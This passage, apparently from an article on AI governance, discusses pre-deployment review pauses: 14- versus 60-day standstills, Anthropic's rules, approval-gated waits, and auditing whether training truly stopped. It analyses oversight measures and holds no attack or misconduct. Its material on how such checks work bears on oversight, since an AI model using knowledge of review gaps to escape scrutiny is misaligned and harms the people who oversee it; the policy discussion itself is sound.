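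These estimates measure how much a standstill slows AI progress. For a review, it matters more whether reviewers can finish before the standstill ends. Fourteen days is short but not useless, and is about as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. Sixty days would allow a full round of tests, a fix and a second round. Anthropic's 14-day rule also doesn't cover other uses of the model, so employees could give it access to the company's systems on the first day, the kind of use that went wrong at OpenAI.

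A fixed wait can end before reviewers have an answer. A wait that ends only when they approve the model avoids this, but it gives the company a reason to hurry them. Combining the two would help, so that the pause lasts until a minimum number of days has passed and the developer has met a set condition. Anthropic's training delay works roughly like this. The company says it will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security isn't satisfactory by January, but Anthropic itself decides what is satisfactory. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments about this, given the current state of risk assessment, but would still rather have the government make the final decision than the companies.

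Outsiders also need a way to check that the work has stopped. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The public can't tell, but an auditor with a dated fingerprint of each model could check when the company first used that model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could verify future commitments to slow down.
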